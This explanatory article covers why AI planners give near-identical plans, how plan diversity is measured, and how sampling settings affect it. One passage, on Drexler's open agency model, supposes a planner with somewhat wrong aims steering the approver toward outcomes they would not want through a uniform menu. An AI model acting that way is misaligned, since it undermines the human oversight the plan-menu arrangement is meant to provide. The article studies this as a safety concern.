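# Techniques for making AI planners propose different plans, and how well they work

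## Why AI planners tend to propose the same plan

People now ask AI systems to draft plans such as company strategies, research programmes and emergency responses. A planner is an AI model, or one session of it, asked to propose a course of action. Users often request several plans at once, and the set that reaches the decision-maker is called the menu. A menu is useful only to the extent that its plans differ, but AI planners have a well-documented tendency to return the same plan in different words. Researchers have tried remedies ranging from making a model's choice of words more random to combining models with different training.

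An invented case shows the problem. A maker of kitchen appliances is losing sales to cheaper rivals, and its director asks an AI model for five plans. The menu reads:

1. Launch a premium range of appliances that connect to an app.
2. Rebuild the brand around design and sustainability.
3. Sell a subscription that bundles appliances with recipes, repairs and upgrades.
4. Let customers order their own colours and features.
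5. Bring out limited editions with well-known chefs.

The five plans have different budgets, timetables and risks, but all of them involve making the product more distinctive and charging more for it. They also depend on the unstated assumption that the customers who left would pay extra for a better appliance. If those customers left because they have less money, all five plans fail. The director has no way to notice this, because the menu has no alternative to compare the plans with, such as cutting costs to compete on price or manufacturing for supermarkets' own brands.

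Real models show a similar tendency. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study that gave business dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. Each dilemma had two possible solutions, such as automating workers' jobs or augmenting them. Advice tailored to each case would have varied, but the models usually favored the same side, often even after the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina) reports that models picked the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly, "regardless of context". Choosing between two options is a much narrower task than drafting a plan, however, so the study is evidence that models share preferences but only indirect evidence that they propose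 a narrow range of plans.

More direct evidence comes from physics. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a research plan 30 times from the same briefing. They did this for two experiments, once with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and once with Claude Fable 5, and scored the overlap between every pair of plans from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.61 to 0.86 for the physical explanations the plans proposed to test, and 0.58 to 0.68 for the methods of analysis. The plans were this similar even though the agents had read fairly different papers beforehand, with an overlap of only 0.30 to 0.41. Fable 5 wrote longer lists than Sonnet 4.6 but rarely included an idea that Sonnet's plans lacked. Some of this agreement reflects competence, since any sound plan for working out how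 many light emitters sit in a crystal will test whether there are one, two or three. A high overlap score cannot show whether plans agree because of the planner's habits or because the problem has few good answers.

### Planners, evaluators and the person who approves

The "open agency model" of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, is an influential source of the idea that AI systems should propose plans for others to judge. Drexler contrasts it with the older picture of advanced AI as a single agent that has its own goals, plans out of sight and then acts. In an open agency, models draft diverse plans in response to a prompt, and various critics help select among them. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets, schedules and monitoring. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that one capable model could fill several of them. In a later essay, *Framework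 for a Hypercapable World*, people make the final choice with advice from AI systems. The evaluator is the person or system that scores the plans.

The safety argument for this arrangement is that other parties can read a written plan and most plans are discarded, so a planner with somewhat wrong aims should do less harm than an agent that acts on its own plans. But this works only if the discarded plans were real alternatives. An evaluator that scores five premium strategies can only find the best premium strategy. If the planner has a blind spot, or leans towards an outcome that the approver would not want, near-identical plans will all share that flaw, and the approver can only accept it or reject every plan. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) similarly argues that, in product development, later screening and refinement can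 improve the candidates but cannot restore variety missing at the start.

Drexler largely assumes that varied plans will be available, and calls generating them "by nature a task for generative models". That description is fair for a model early in its training, but much less accurate for the finished products people use.

### How the sameness arises

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The user's request is called the prompt, and a session is a single conversation with no access to any other. If a hundred sessions receive the same prompt, they all start from the same probabilities and differ only because of the random draws.

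Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text by millions of authors. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This phase usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and training on human preferences, in which people rate or compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones those people prefer.

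Pretraining merges many people's knowledge into one distribution. Deng and colleagues contrast this with a human population, where knowledge stays divided among people. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows migration routes, while a software engineer might turn a workout into a game. Merging should not by itself make separate answers alike. Drawing from the merged distribution is roughly like picking an author at random and taking that author's answer, so a hundred draws could be as varied as a hundred authors. However, the sessions lack the separate knowledge that keeps a birdwatcher thinking about birds whatever is popular. They all share one distribution, so any later change that favours the popular answers affects every session at once.

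Preference training makes a change of just this kind. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and trust what is easy to read. The paper writes the rating, or reward, that an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

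Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer does its job, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the answer (a stand-in for how typical it is), and $\epsilon$ is noise. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters favor more typical text even when it is no more useful. To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. It did, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. But typical answers may also be clearer or more complete than equally correct alternatives, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects real merit.

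The consequence follows from how preference training works. It maximises the reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its pretrained version. The model that best meets both demands is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them and drops out, leaving the pretrained probabilities raised to a power greater than one. Suppose three approaches to a problem are equally sound and the pretrained model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 5$, these become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and the chance that five separate sessions all propose the same approach rises from 3% to 66%. Typicality breaks the tie, and such ties are probably common in planning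 because a rater who reads several reasonable strategies cannot know which would have worked.

In the last step, people use the model, and each session samples from the same narrowed distribution. Researchers call the result mode collapse, where a model returns a few typical answers although many valid ones exist. *Verbalized Sampling* opens with an example in which five requests for a joke about coffee all return the same pun about a mugging. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme form, in which more than 94% of calls produced the same option on prompts that called for an even choice. On some of these prompts, the leading token was over a million times as probable as the alternative.

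It is less certain how much of the narrowing comes from preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason step by step, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples, removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety, and preference training removed another 4%. In the general-purpose version, the losses were 38% and 23%. The examples came largely from other finished models and may have passed on those models' narrowness, so typicality bias could still have contributed indirectly.

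The same experiment is relevant to the appliance menu because, on story writing, the reasoning version's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Some of that loss is harmless, since training also removes wrong answers, which add variety. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing among correct answers on tasks with checkable answers. Real narrowing accounted for 38% of the drop on short programming problems and 83% on instructions about format.

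Using a larger model does not solve the problem. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on story writing. The larger models wrote more varied stories before post-training, but generally less varied ones afterwards. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning examples that cover a narrow range of meanings, which larger models fit more closely. Collapse is not inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are instead too varied for their target, depending on the model and the data. Switching to another company's model may not help a user whose model has collapsed, since Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found different companies' models converging on similar answers.

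Models produce less varied ideas than people, starting with the first idea. Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each, one at a time, and sorted the ideas by setting, need served and product type. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of the three, and GPT-4o's covered 89. The first ideas from groups of ten people covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for groups of ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for the newer gpt-5.6-sol. After that, people and GPT-4o sessions added new categories at almost the same rate, about one per idea. Both show fixation, in which earlier ideas narrow the later ones. A model's own earlier text becomes part of what it predicts from, so a list that opens with a connected appliance tends to continue with more of them. Fixation therefore limits the variety of plans drawn from one long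 session, and plans from five fresh sessions still lack variety because the sessions start from similar ideas.

### Three things that variety may be for

People can ask for diverse plans for different reasons. Some will carry out only one plan and want it to be as good as possible. Diversity helps them by giving the evaluator more to choose from. If the qualities of five plans are independent and normally distributed, the best plan will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If their qualities have a correlation of 0.9, as they might when all five plans depend on one assumption about customers, the advantage falls to 0.37 standard deviations.

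Others want coverage, which means seeing the main possibilities, including those they will reject. A price-cutting plan might score lower than all five premium plans on the appliance maker's menu and still be the most useful of the six, because the director would see from it that the other five share an approach.

A third aim is for planners to make independent mistakes. This matters to a company that hedges by running several plans at once, and to anyone who treats agreement among planners as evidence. If five planners recommend the same supplier, their agreement is weak evidence if they all got their information about it from the same outdated article.

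A technique can achieve one of these aims but not another. Generating fifty variants of the premium strategy may produce an excellent version of it without improving coverage. Asking one model to answer as a nurse, a farmer and an accountant may produce three distinct approaches that all repeat the same false sales figure, because they all draw on the same training. Two separately trained models might propose identical plans. That adds nothing to coverage, but if the models make different mistakes, their agreement is a reason to trust the plan.

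## Measuring whether plans really differ

The director of the appliance company needs a way to tell that the five plans amount to one approach. There is no single accepted measure of variety, and different measures can disagree about the same set of texts. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) puts 22 automatic measures into one software tool. A practitioner would usually start with an automatic similarity score, then count the kinds of plan, check how evenly the plans fall among them, and finally compare the plans with a list of approaches from another source.

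### Similarity scores from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. For $n$ plans with embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the usual summary is the average over all pairs of different plans:

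$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos(v_a, v_b), \qquad \cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{|v_a|\,|v_b|}$$

Some researchers report $1 - \bar{s}$ instead and call it the mean pairwise distance, so that a higher number means more variety. Most studies use one of these two measures because software can compute either for thousands of plans in minutes.

The main weakness of embeddings is that they respond to wording as well as meaning. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of fitness ideas. Two people made almost the same suggestion, to eat more fruit and vegetables every day, but their ideas scored only 0.37 for similarity because they phrased them differently. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Since people vary their phrasing and models tend to repeat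 theirs, embeddings tend to exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are. When Deng and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o, the standardised gap was two to three times as large with an embedding measure as with categories based on meaning, although the order of the groups from least to most varied stayed the same.

Measured variety also depends on the embedding model. Su and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding trained to capture meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the models' essays. With an embedding trained to capture style, the figures were 0.348 and 0.089. The models' essays were much more uniform in style but, on this measure, equally varied in content. However, the essays covered many topics, so most pairs probably answered different questions. Differences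 in topic could easily hide a lack of variety among answers to the same question, which is what matters for a menu.

An average distance can also hide duplicates. Suppose ten plans are all 0.30 apart. If a planner replaces them with five plans that are still 0.30 apart and a near-copy of each, 0.02 from its original, the mean distance only falls to 0.27, but the distance from each plan to its nearest neighbour falls to 0.02. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports this nearest-neighbour distance alongside the average, and reporting both would also help anyone screening a large pool of plans.

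Embedding scores are a reasonable way to find which technique gives more variety over hundreds of runs, but they are weaker evidence of whether the ten plans given to a director differ. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared embedding scores with scores from an AI judge and with a count of shared word sequences, using five generation methods on 12 combinations of model and dataset. For novelty, the embedding scores and the judge's scores gave almost the same ranking of methods, with a correlation of 0.91 across conditions. The measures agreed less on individual responses and on single sets of ten.

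### Counting categories and combinations

The obvious alternative is to sort the plans by what they propose and count the kinds. Deng and colleagues, who did this with their fitness ideas, computed three numbers from the labels. If $c_k(i)$ is the label of idea $i$ on dimension $k$ (setting, need or product type), these are

$$T_{\text{cat}} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \bigl|\{c_k(i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\bigr|, \qquad T_{\text{comb}} = \bigl|\{(c_1(i), c_2(i), c_3(i))\}_{i=1}^{n}\bigr|$$

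and the average number of dimensions on which a pair of ideas differs. Take a coaching subscription for endurance that helps users track their progress, and a piece of smart equipment for building strength that does the same. The pair covers five categories (two settings, one need and two product types) and two combinations, and the ideas differ on two dimensions out of three.

It helps to look at each dimension separately, because a count of combinations can hide a lack of variety in one of them. The five plans in the appliance menu could be sorted by which part of the business would change and by how the company would win customers back. The menu looks fairly varied in what would change, with three plans that change the product, one that changes the brand and one that changes how customers pay. But all five would win customers back the same way, by offering something more distinctive at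 a higher price. A director who saw only that the menu has three combinations might be satisfied with it.

Category counts depend on how the categories are drawn. Deng and colleagues had one model label the ideas in detail and merge the labels into 21 categories. They then split or removed categories that overlapped or mixed separate concepts, which gave 28, and had another model relabel every idea. Someone else could have arrived at 15 or 60 categories, with different counts for the same ideas. Counts also grow with the number of plans, so only sets of plans of the same size can be compared fairly. Counts also give a category with one plan the same weight as a category with fifty.

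### Effective number

The effective number corrects for that last problem. If a share $p_i$ of the plans takes approach $i$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess the approach of a plan drawn at random. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into a number of approaches, so five equally common approaches give exactly 5.

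Suppose a planner writes ten plans, of which seven take one approach, two take another and one takes a third. The entropy is $0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802$, so the effective number of approaches is $e^{0.802} \approx 2.2$, compared with a plain count of 3. If the plans had split 4, 3 and 3, the effective number would have been almost 3.

The result still depends on how the labeller groups the plans, and the formula can't determine which grouping is right. If the labeller splits the seven similar plans into four that add technology and three that improve the design, the effective number of the same ten plans rises from 2.2 to 3.6.

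Effective number is more useful for judging a planner than for judging a finished menu. A value of 2.2 means that the planner produces one approach far more often than the others, so another ten plans will mostly repeat it. But a director who wants to see the main possibilities can keep one plan of each kind and discard the other seven. The remaining three plans have an effective number of 3 and include every approach from the original ten.

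A related measure, the Vendi Score, doesn't require categories. It replaces the shares $p_i$ with the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between plans, each divided by the number of plans. Eigenvalues describe how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, so the score is roughly the number of independent directions in which the plans vary. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), its ranking of sets of proposals agreed with the majority of human judges 87% of the time, more often than the other automatic measures compared. All of those sets were coherent and on topic, which matters because nonsensical plans can also score high.

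However, the Vendi Score depends on the scale of the embedding similarities. Ten plans that all have a similarity of 0.7 to one another get a score of 3.2, even if a careful reader would call them ten different approaches. As the next dispute shows, 0.7 is an ordinary similarity for different ideas that answer the same request. The score is useful for comparing two sets of plans written to the same brief, with the same embedding model and the same number of plans, but a score of 3.2 should not be reported as "3.2 distinct plans".

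### Coverage of a reference set

All the measures so far look only at the plans on the menu and cannot detect what is missing. For that, someone has to supply a list of approaches from another source, such as past cases, a textbook or a group of people who worked on the problem without seeing the menu. If $R$ is this reference set, $M$ is the menu and $d$ is the distance between two plans, coverage is the share of reference approaches that have a plan close to them:

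$$\text{coverage}(M, R) = \frac{1}{|R|} \, \Bigl| \bigl\{ r \in R : \min_{m \in M} d(r, m) \le \tau \bigr\} \Bigr|$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest distance at which two plans count as a match. Suppose the appliance maker's managers list eight ways in which companies have responded to cheaper rivals, including cutting costs, supplying supermarkets, buying a rival and leaving the market. A menu of five premium plans might match one of the eight, which is a coverage of 12.5%.

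Of the four measures, only this one would have shown the director that low-price plans were missing. It doesn't count good ideas that aren't on the list, and it is not very informative if the same model wrote both the list and the menu, because both will have the same gaps. Matching with embeddings also has the problem of the kettlebell and the jump rope. For a menu of five or ten plans, it is better for a person to decide what matches.

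### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that models give similar responses rests on embedding scores, and a recent argument over it shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In October 2025, Jiang and colleagues published a study of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 responses to each request from each model and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Some were identical. For example, two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

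Their most quoted example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 responses seemed to fall into two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a small one in which it is a weaver.

In September 2026, a second group of researchers published a reanalysis of responses from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and 750 new responses from 15 mostly newer models. They first checked whether the shared responses really formed two groups. A two-dimensional plot of these responses keeps only about 18% of the variation in the embeddings, so two blobs in the plot may not be two groups in the data. Automatic clustering was inconclusive, with three methods finding 4, 5 and 42 clusters. The researchers therefore had an AI model read every response and record what it compared time to. Of the shared responses, 90.2% compared time to a river,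 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving.

The claim of two clusters is wrong, but the responses still show little variety, with one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones. Much of the tail came from a single model that answered with long lists of metaphors. The effective number of comparisons was 7.1 with that model included and 2.0 without it. Lists also inflated the effective number for the new responses, which was 6.2 overall but 1.9 among the 617 responses that offered just one metaphor. Anyone who reports an effective number should therefore say whether a response could count more than once. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that the critics tried, so the example makes models look more uniform than they are on most subjects.

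The critics' second objection is that the baseline compares responses to unrelated requests. Two responses to the same request share a subject, language, format and rough length, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. A fairer baseline is pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The critics identified such pairs in two ways. On 15 requests, an AI model labelled the core idea of each response, and pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70. On all 50 requests they examined, the critics used automatic clusters instead and got 0.72. Most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request.

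Responses from the same model are still closer to each other than different ideas would be, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison with 0.1 suggests. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% scored above 0.8 with the AI labels and 32% with the clusters. In the original study, 61% of same-model pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Same-model pairs are thus two to three times as likely to score that high as pairs with different ideas.

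In the same data, a single similarity score is a weak guide to whether two plans share an idea. A randomly chosen pair that shares an idea scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that does not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rule such as "plans above 0.8 are duplicates" will therefore miss many duplicates and wrongly flag many plans that differ.

Jiang and colleagues also measured whether similar responses come from the same model or from different ones. For each request, they took the 50 most similar responses out of 1,250 and found that about 8 of the 25 models had contributed to them. The number would be 1 if each model had its own style of answer, and about 22 if responses didn't depend on which model wrote them. The result is closer to the first case, but there is no comparable figure for 25 truly varied authors.

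The third objection is that the study had no human baseline. Time as a river is a very old metaphor, and a group of people might also choose it most of the time. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues more generally that scores for model output alone cannot show whether models' answers are more alike than people's ordinarily are. The critics tried to collect human answers to three requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

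A month later, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using different requests and models. They gave 23 models with downloadable weights 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered for a public dataset. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. Models were also more repetitive than people in every language on a measure that uses shared four-character strings instead of embeddings, so the finding that people vary more on the same request does not depend on one embedding model.

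The size of the gap is less certain, partly because there were only about three human answers per request. The models' answers were also four times as long, although cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the result. If embeddings exaggerate the difference between people and models as much as they did in the fitness experiment, part of the gap is a difference in phrasing. Eight of the 253 pairs of models appeared more varied than people, but all eight included one of two very small models whose output outside English was incoherent. A high variety score is therefore useful only after someone has checked that the plans make sense.

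Jiang and colleagues changed some of their wording between versions. The version the critics quote says the metaphors "form just two primary clusters". In another, the caption describes two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional picture, and the text says the number for unrelated requests is not a matched baseline.

### What rewording the request changed

The last part of the dispute is about remedies. Jiang and colleagues found that their sampling method left most of the similarity in place, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. The critics replied that the failure of one sampling method doesn't show that other easy measures, such as a different prompt, would fail too. They tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor on 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 responses for each combination. One asked for a creative metaphor, one for a metaphor that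 avoids clichés, and one for a metaphor that draws on an unexpected field. Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and the last told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

All five raised the embedding measures within each model and in the pooled responses. The poet had the largest effect. In the pooled responses, the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread in, rose from 44 to 120. The poet's responses were about a quarter shorter than the originals, so extra length does not explain the gain.

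The critics then checked whether rewording the request produced more ideas. They had an AI model assign one core idea to each of 100 responses per topic, for the original request and for two of the rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 with the original to 4.0 with each rewording, but the change was not statistically significant. So the rewording nearly tripled an embedding measure but had no clear effect on the number of ideas.

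This does not prove that the extra spread was only stylistic. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeller could classify. But the labeller only counted an idea if at least ten responses expressed it, and the share of responses that fitted no such idea rose from 20% to around 40%. Some of those may have been new ideas that appeared once or twice, which is what someone looking for an unusual plan would want. Others may have been the usual ideas in obscure language. The critics also did not measure quality. For someone building a menu of plans, a higher embedding score after a change of prompt is a reason to read the plans and count the approaches, but the score alone does not show that the approaches differ more.

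### Testing a menu

For a set of up to about 20 plans, having people read and label them is practical and more reliable than any similarity score. To remove differences in wording, someone first summarises each plan in two plain sentences, one for what the organisation would do and one for why that would solve the problem, leaving out product names, slogans and budgets. A labeller then reads the summaries in random order without knowing which planner or prompt produced each plan, because people who have just adopted a new technique tend to see variety in its output.

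The labeller groups plans that would solve the problem by the same means. This rule should be fixed in advance, because splitting a group changes the effective number a lot. A second labeller should work separately, and plans on which the two disagree need another look. In the metaphor study, a second AI reader that saw only the text gave the same main label as the first in 96 to 100% of cases, once synonyms were merged. Strategies are harder to sort than metaphors, and two AI labellers may make the same mistakes, so at least one labeller should be a person.

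The second step is to count the approaches. With a pool of 50 or more plans, the effective number is worth adding, and embeddings can flag the closest pairs for a person to read. A human figure is useful for comparison, and it can come from a few people who write plans for the same brief before they see the menu. They have to work without AI. Deng and colleagues excluded 22 of the 121 people recruited for their experiment because they spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens.

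Counting approaches is not enough, because plans that work by different means can still depend on the same belief. The third step is to write down, for each plan, what would have to be true for it to succeed, and to look for entries that appear under every plan. For the appliance menu, the list might look like this:

| What would have to be true | Plans that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Customers who left would pay more for a better appliance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
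| The company can pay for the change before sales recover | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| People want to control a kitchen appliance from a phone | 1 |
| Customers would accept a monthly payment | 3 |
| The factory can make small batches at a reasonable cost | 4, 5 |
| Well-known chefs would attract new buyers | 5 |

The first two rows are the main concern. If there is a 40% chance that former customers would not pay more, the chance that all five plans fail is at least 40%, and adding more premium plans does not reduce it. If each plan instead depended on a different assumption, each independent of the others and with a 40% chance of being false, the chance that all five assumptions were false would be about 1%.

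Shared assumptions are hard to spot because they often go unstated. The planner that wrote the plans is a poor choice for listing them, since it may leave out of the list whatever it took for granted in the plans. A person who knows the customers, the factory or the accounts is more likely to notice. It also helps to ask of each plan how it could be carried out perfectly and still fail. Not every shared assumption is a fault, as all plans for a kitchen appliance maker can safely assume that people will go on cooking. The test is whether the assumption could plausibly be false and whether the decision would change if it were. (Whether several models make the same factual mistakes is a separate matter, which requires questions with known answers.)

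When an assumption fails the test, the director can check it directly, for example by asking twenty former customers why they left. The director can also ask for another plan and state the opposite as a fact, telling the planner that the customers have less money than before and will buy the cheapest appliance that works.

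## Raising the sampling temperature

The simplest way to get different plans from one model is to raise its temperature, a setting usually between 0 and 2. A higher temperature makes less likely next tokens more probable, so the model's choice of words becomes more random. People often try this first because it only requires changing one number, and the prompt stays the same. It usually adds only a little variety before the text starts to break down.

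The probabilities from which a model draws each token come from scores called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the model picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

At a temperature of $T = 1$, the model samples from the probabilities it learned in training. As $T$ approaches 0, it almost always picks the token with the highest logit. Above 1, the probabilities become more even.

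Suppose the appliance maker's planner is about to write the first word of a plan, and there are three sensible choices: "Launch" (a premium range) with a logit of 4, "Cut" (costs) with a logit of 2, and "Supply" (supermarkets) with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. At temperature 2, the logits are halved to 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The effective number of first words rises from 1.7 to 2.5.

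A real vocabulary also contains many thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point. Adding just 1,000 such tokens, each with a logit of -6, changes the picture:

| Temperature | "Launch" | "Cut" | "Supply" | 1,000 invalid tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | 11.0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 1.5 | 37.4% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 80.9% |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the ratio between any two token probabilities with its square root. "Launch" goes from about 22,000 times as likely as any single invalid token to only 148 times as likely. Because there are a thousand invalid tokens, together they become almost seven times as likely as "Launch". The sensible openings become more even relative to one another, but each is less likely than before, so the model produces nonsense before it produces much variety.

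The temperature at which this happens depends on the model. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reports that, for LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5, variety generally rose with temperature, while quality held roughly steady up to 1.0 and fell sharply above it. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 made an OLMo model's continuations as varied overall as those in its training data, but the distribution of continuations still differed from that in the data.

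### Cutting off unlikely tokens

The usual response to this problem is to discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. Three rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

In the example at temperature 2, top-k with $k = 3$ keeps only the three valid openings, but nobody knows in advance that there are three. With $k = 50$, it also keeps 47 invalid tokens, and the model picks one of them 17% of the time. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps 877 invalid tokens to reach 90%, and the model picks an invalid one 79% of the time. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 1.2%, which leaves just the three valid openings.

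Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p for this reason. It excludes more words when the model is confident and fewer when it is unsure. In one example, a sentence about rainbows breaks off just before the word "light". Raising the temperature to 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98% to 34%, and much of the rest goes to unsuitable words. Min-p removes every candidate except "light" and "sunlight".

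### Valid and invalid tokens overlap

All three rules assume that sensible tokens rank above senseless ones. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in 14 models and found that it often fails. The paper calls a model order-calibrated if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one.

In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had begun a story with the word "In". The researchers forced it to continue with different candidate tokens, let it finish each story in the most likely way, and had an AI judge score each result out of 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality. The top-ranked token, "2045", and "Obsidian", at rank 201, both led to stories that scored 10. The token at rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded" and scored 7, and the one at rank 508 put a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence and scored 5. But "Eco-Station", at rank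 10,002, scored 10. A cutoff loose enough to keep that opening would also allow many bad ones. The judge agreed with human raters about 81% of the time on which texts were valid.

Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. When 80% of the kept tokens had to be valid, only a small share of the valid continuations was kept at any model size, and that share did not rise steadily with size.

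Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested how much variety the cutoffs lose by building a filter that drew the first two tokens of each answer only from tokens already labelled valid. They compared it with ordinary methods, each at the settings that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80% of the output valid. The average distance between embeddings was 0.40 with the filter, 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with either top-p or no cutoff. These averages have wide margins of 0.11 to 0.15 either way. The filter is impractical because someone must test the tokens beforehand, but the results suggest that models can write more varied answers than ordinary sampling produces.

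The other fault is poor shape calibration. A shape-calibrated model would give each token a probability proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. Real models put most of the probability on a few tokens and spread the rest over a long tail that mixes valid and invalid tokens.

When asked to name a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the valid tokens first. A cutoff given only the number of valid tokens at each step could therefore produce every state equally often without errors. Top-k, top-p and min-p all did worse, even at their best temperatures, because no fixed setting kept the right number of tokens at every step. The fault in this task was therefore in the cutoff rather than the model's ranking. Drafting a plan is harder because nobody can supply the number of sensible next words.

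### What happens over a long plan

These losses multiply as a text gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved this for an idealised model that ranks valid tokens first and whose probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Let $m$ be the number of points in a text at which more than one token is valid, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest share of texts that may contain an error. Their measure of diversity is the effective number of valid texts the model produces, divided by the number that exist. For any temperature that meets the error limit,

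$$\text{diversity} \le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$$

where $c(\epsilon)$ is positive and approaches $\ln 2$ as the limit gets stricter. At that extreme, each extra choice at least halves the share of valid texts that the model effectively covers. A companion theorem reaches a similar conclusion for cutoffs. If a strict cutoff has to discard a fixed share of the valid continuations at many points in a text, the share of valid texts it can still reach shrinks exponentially.

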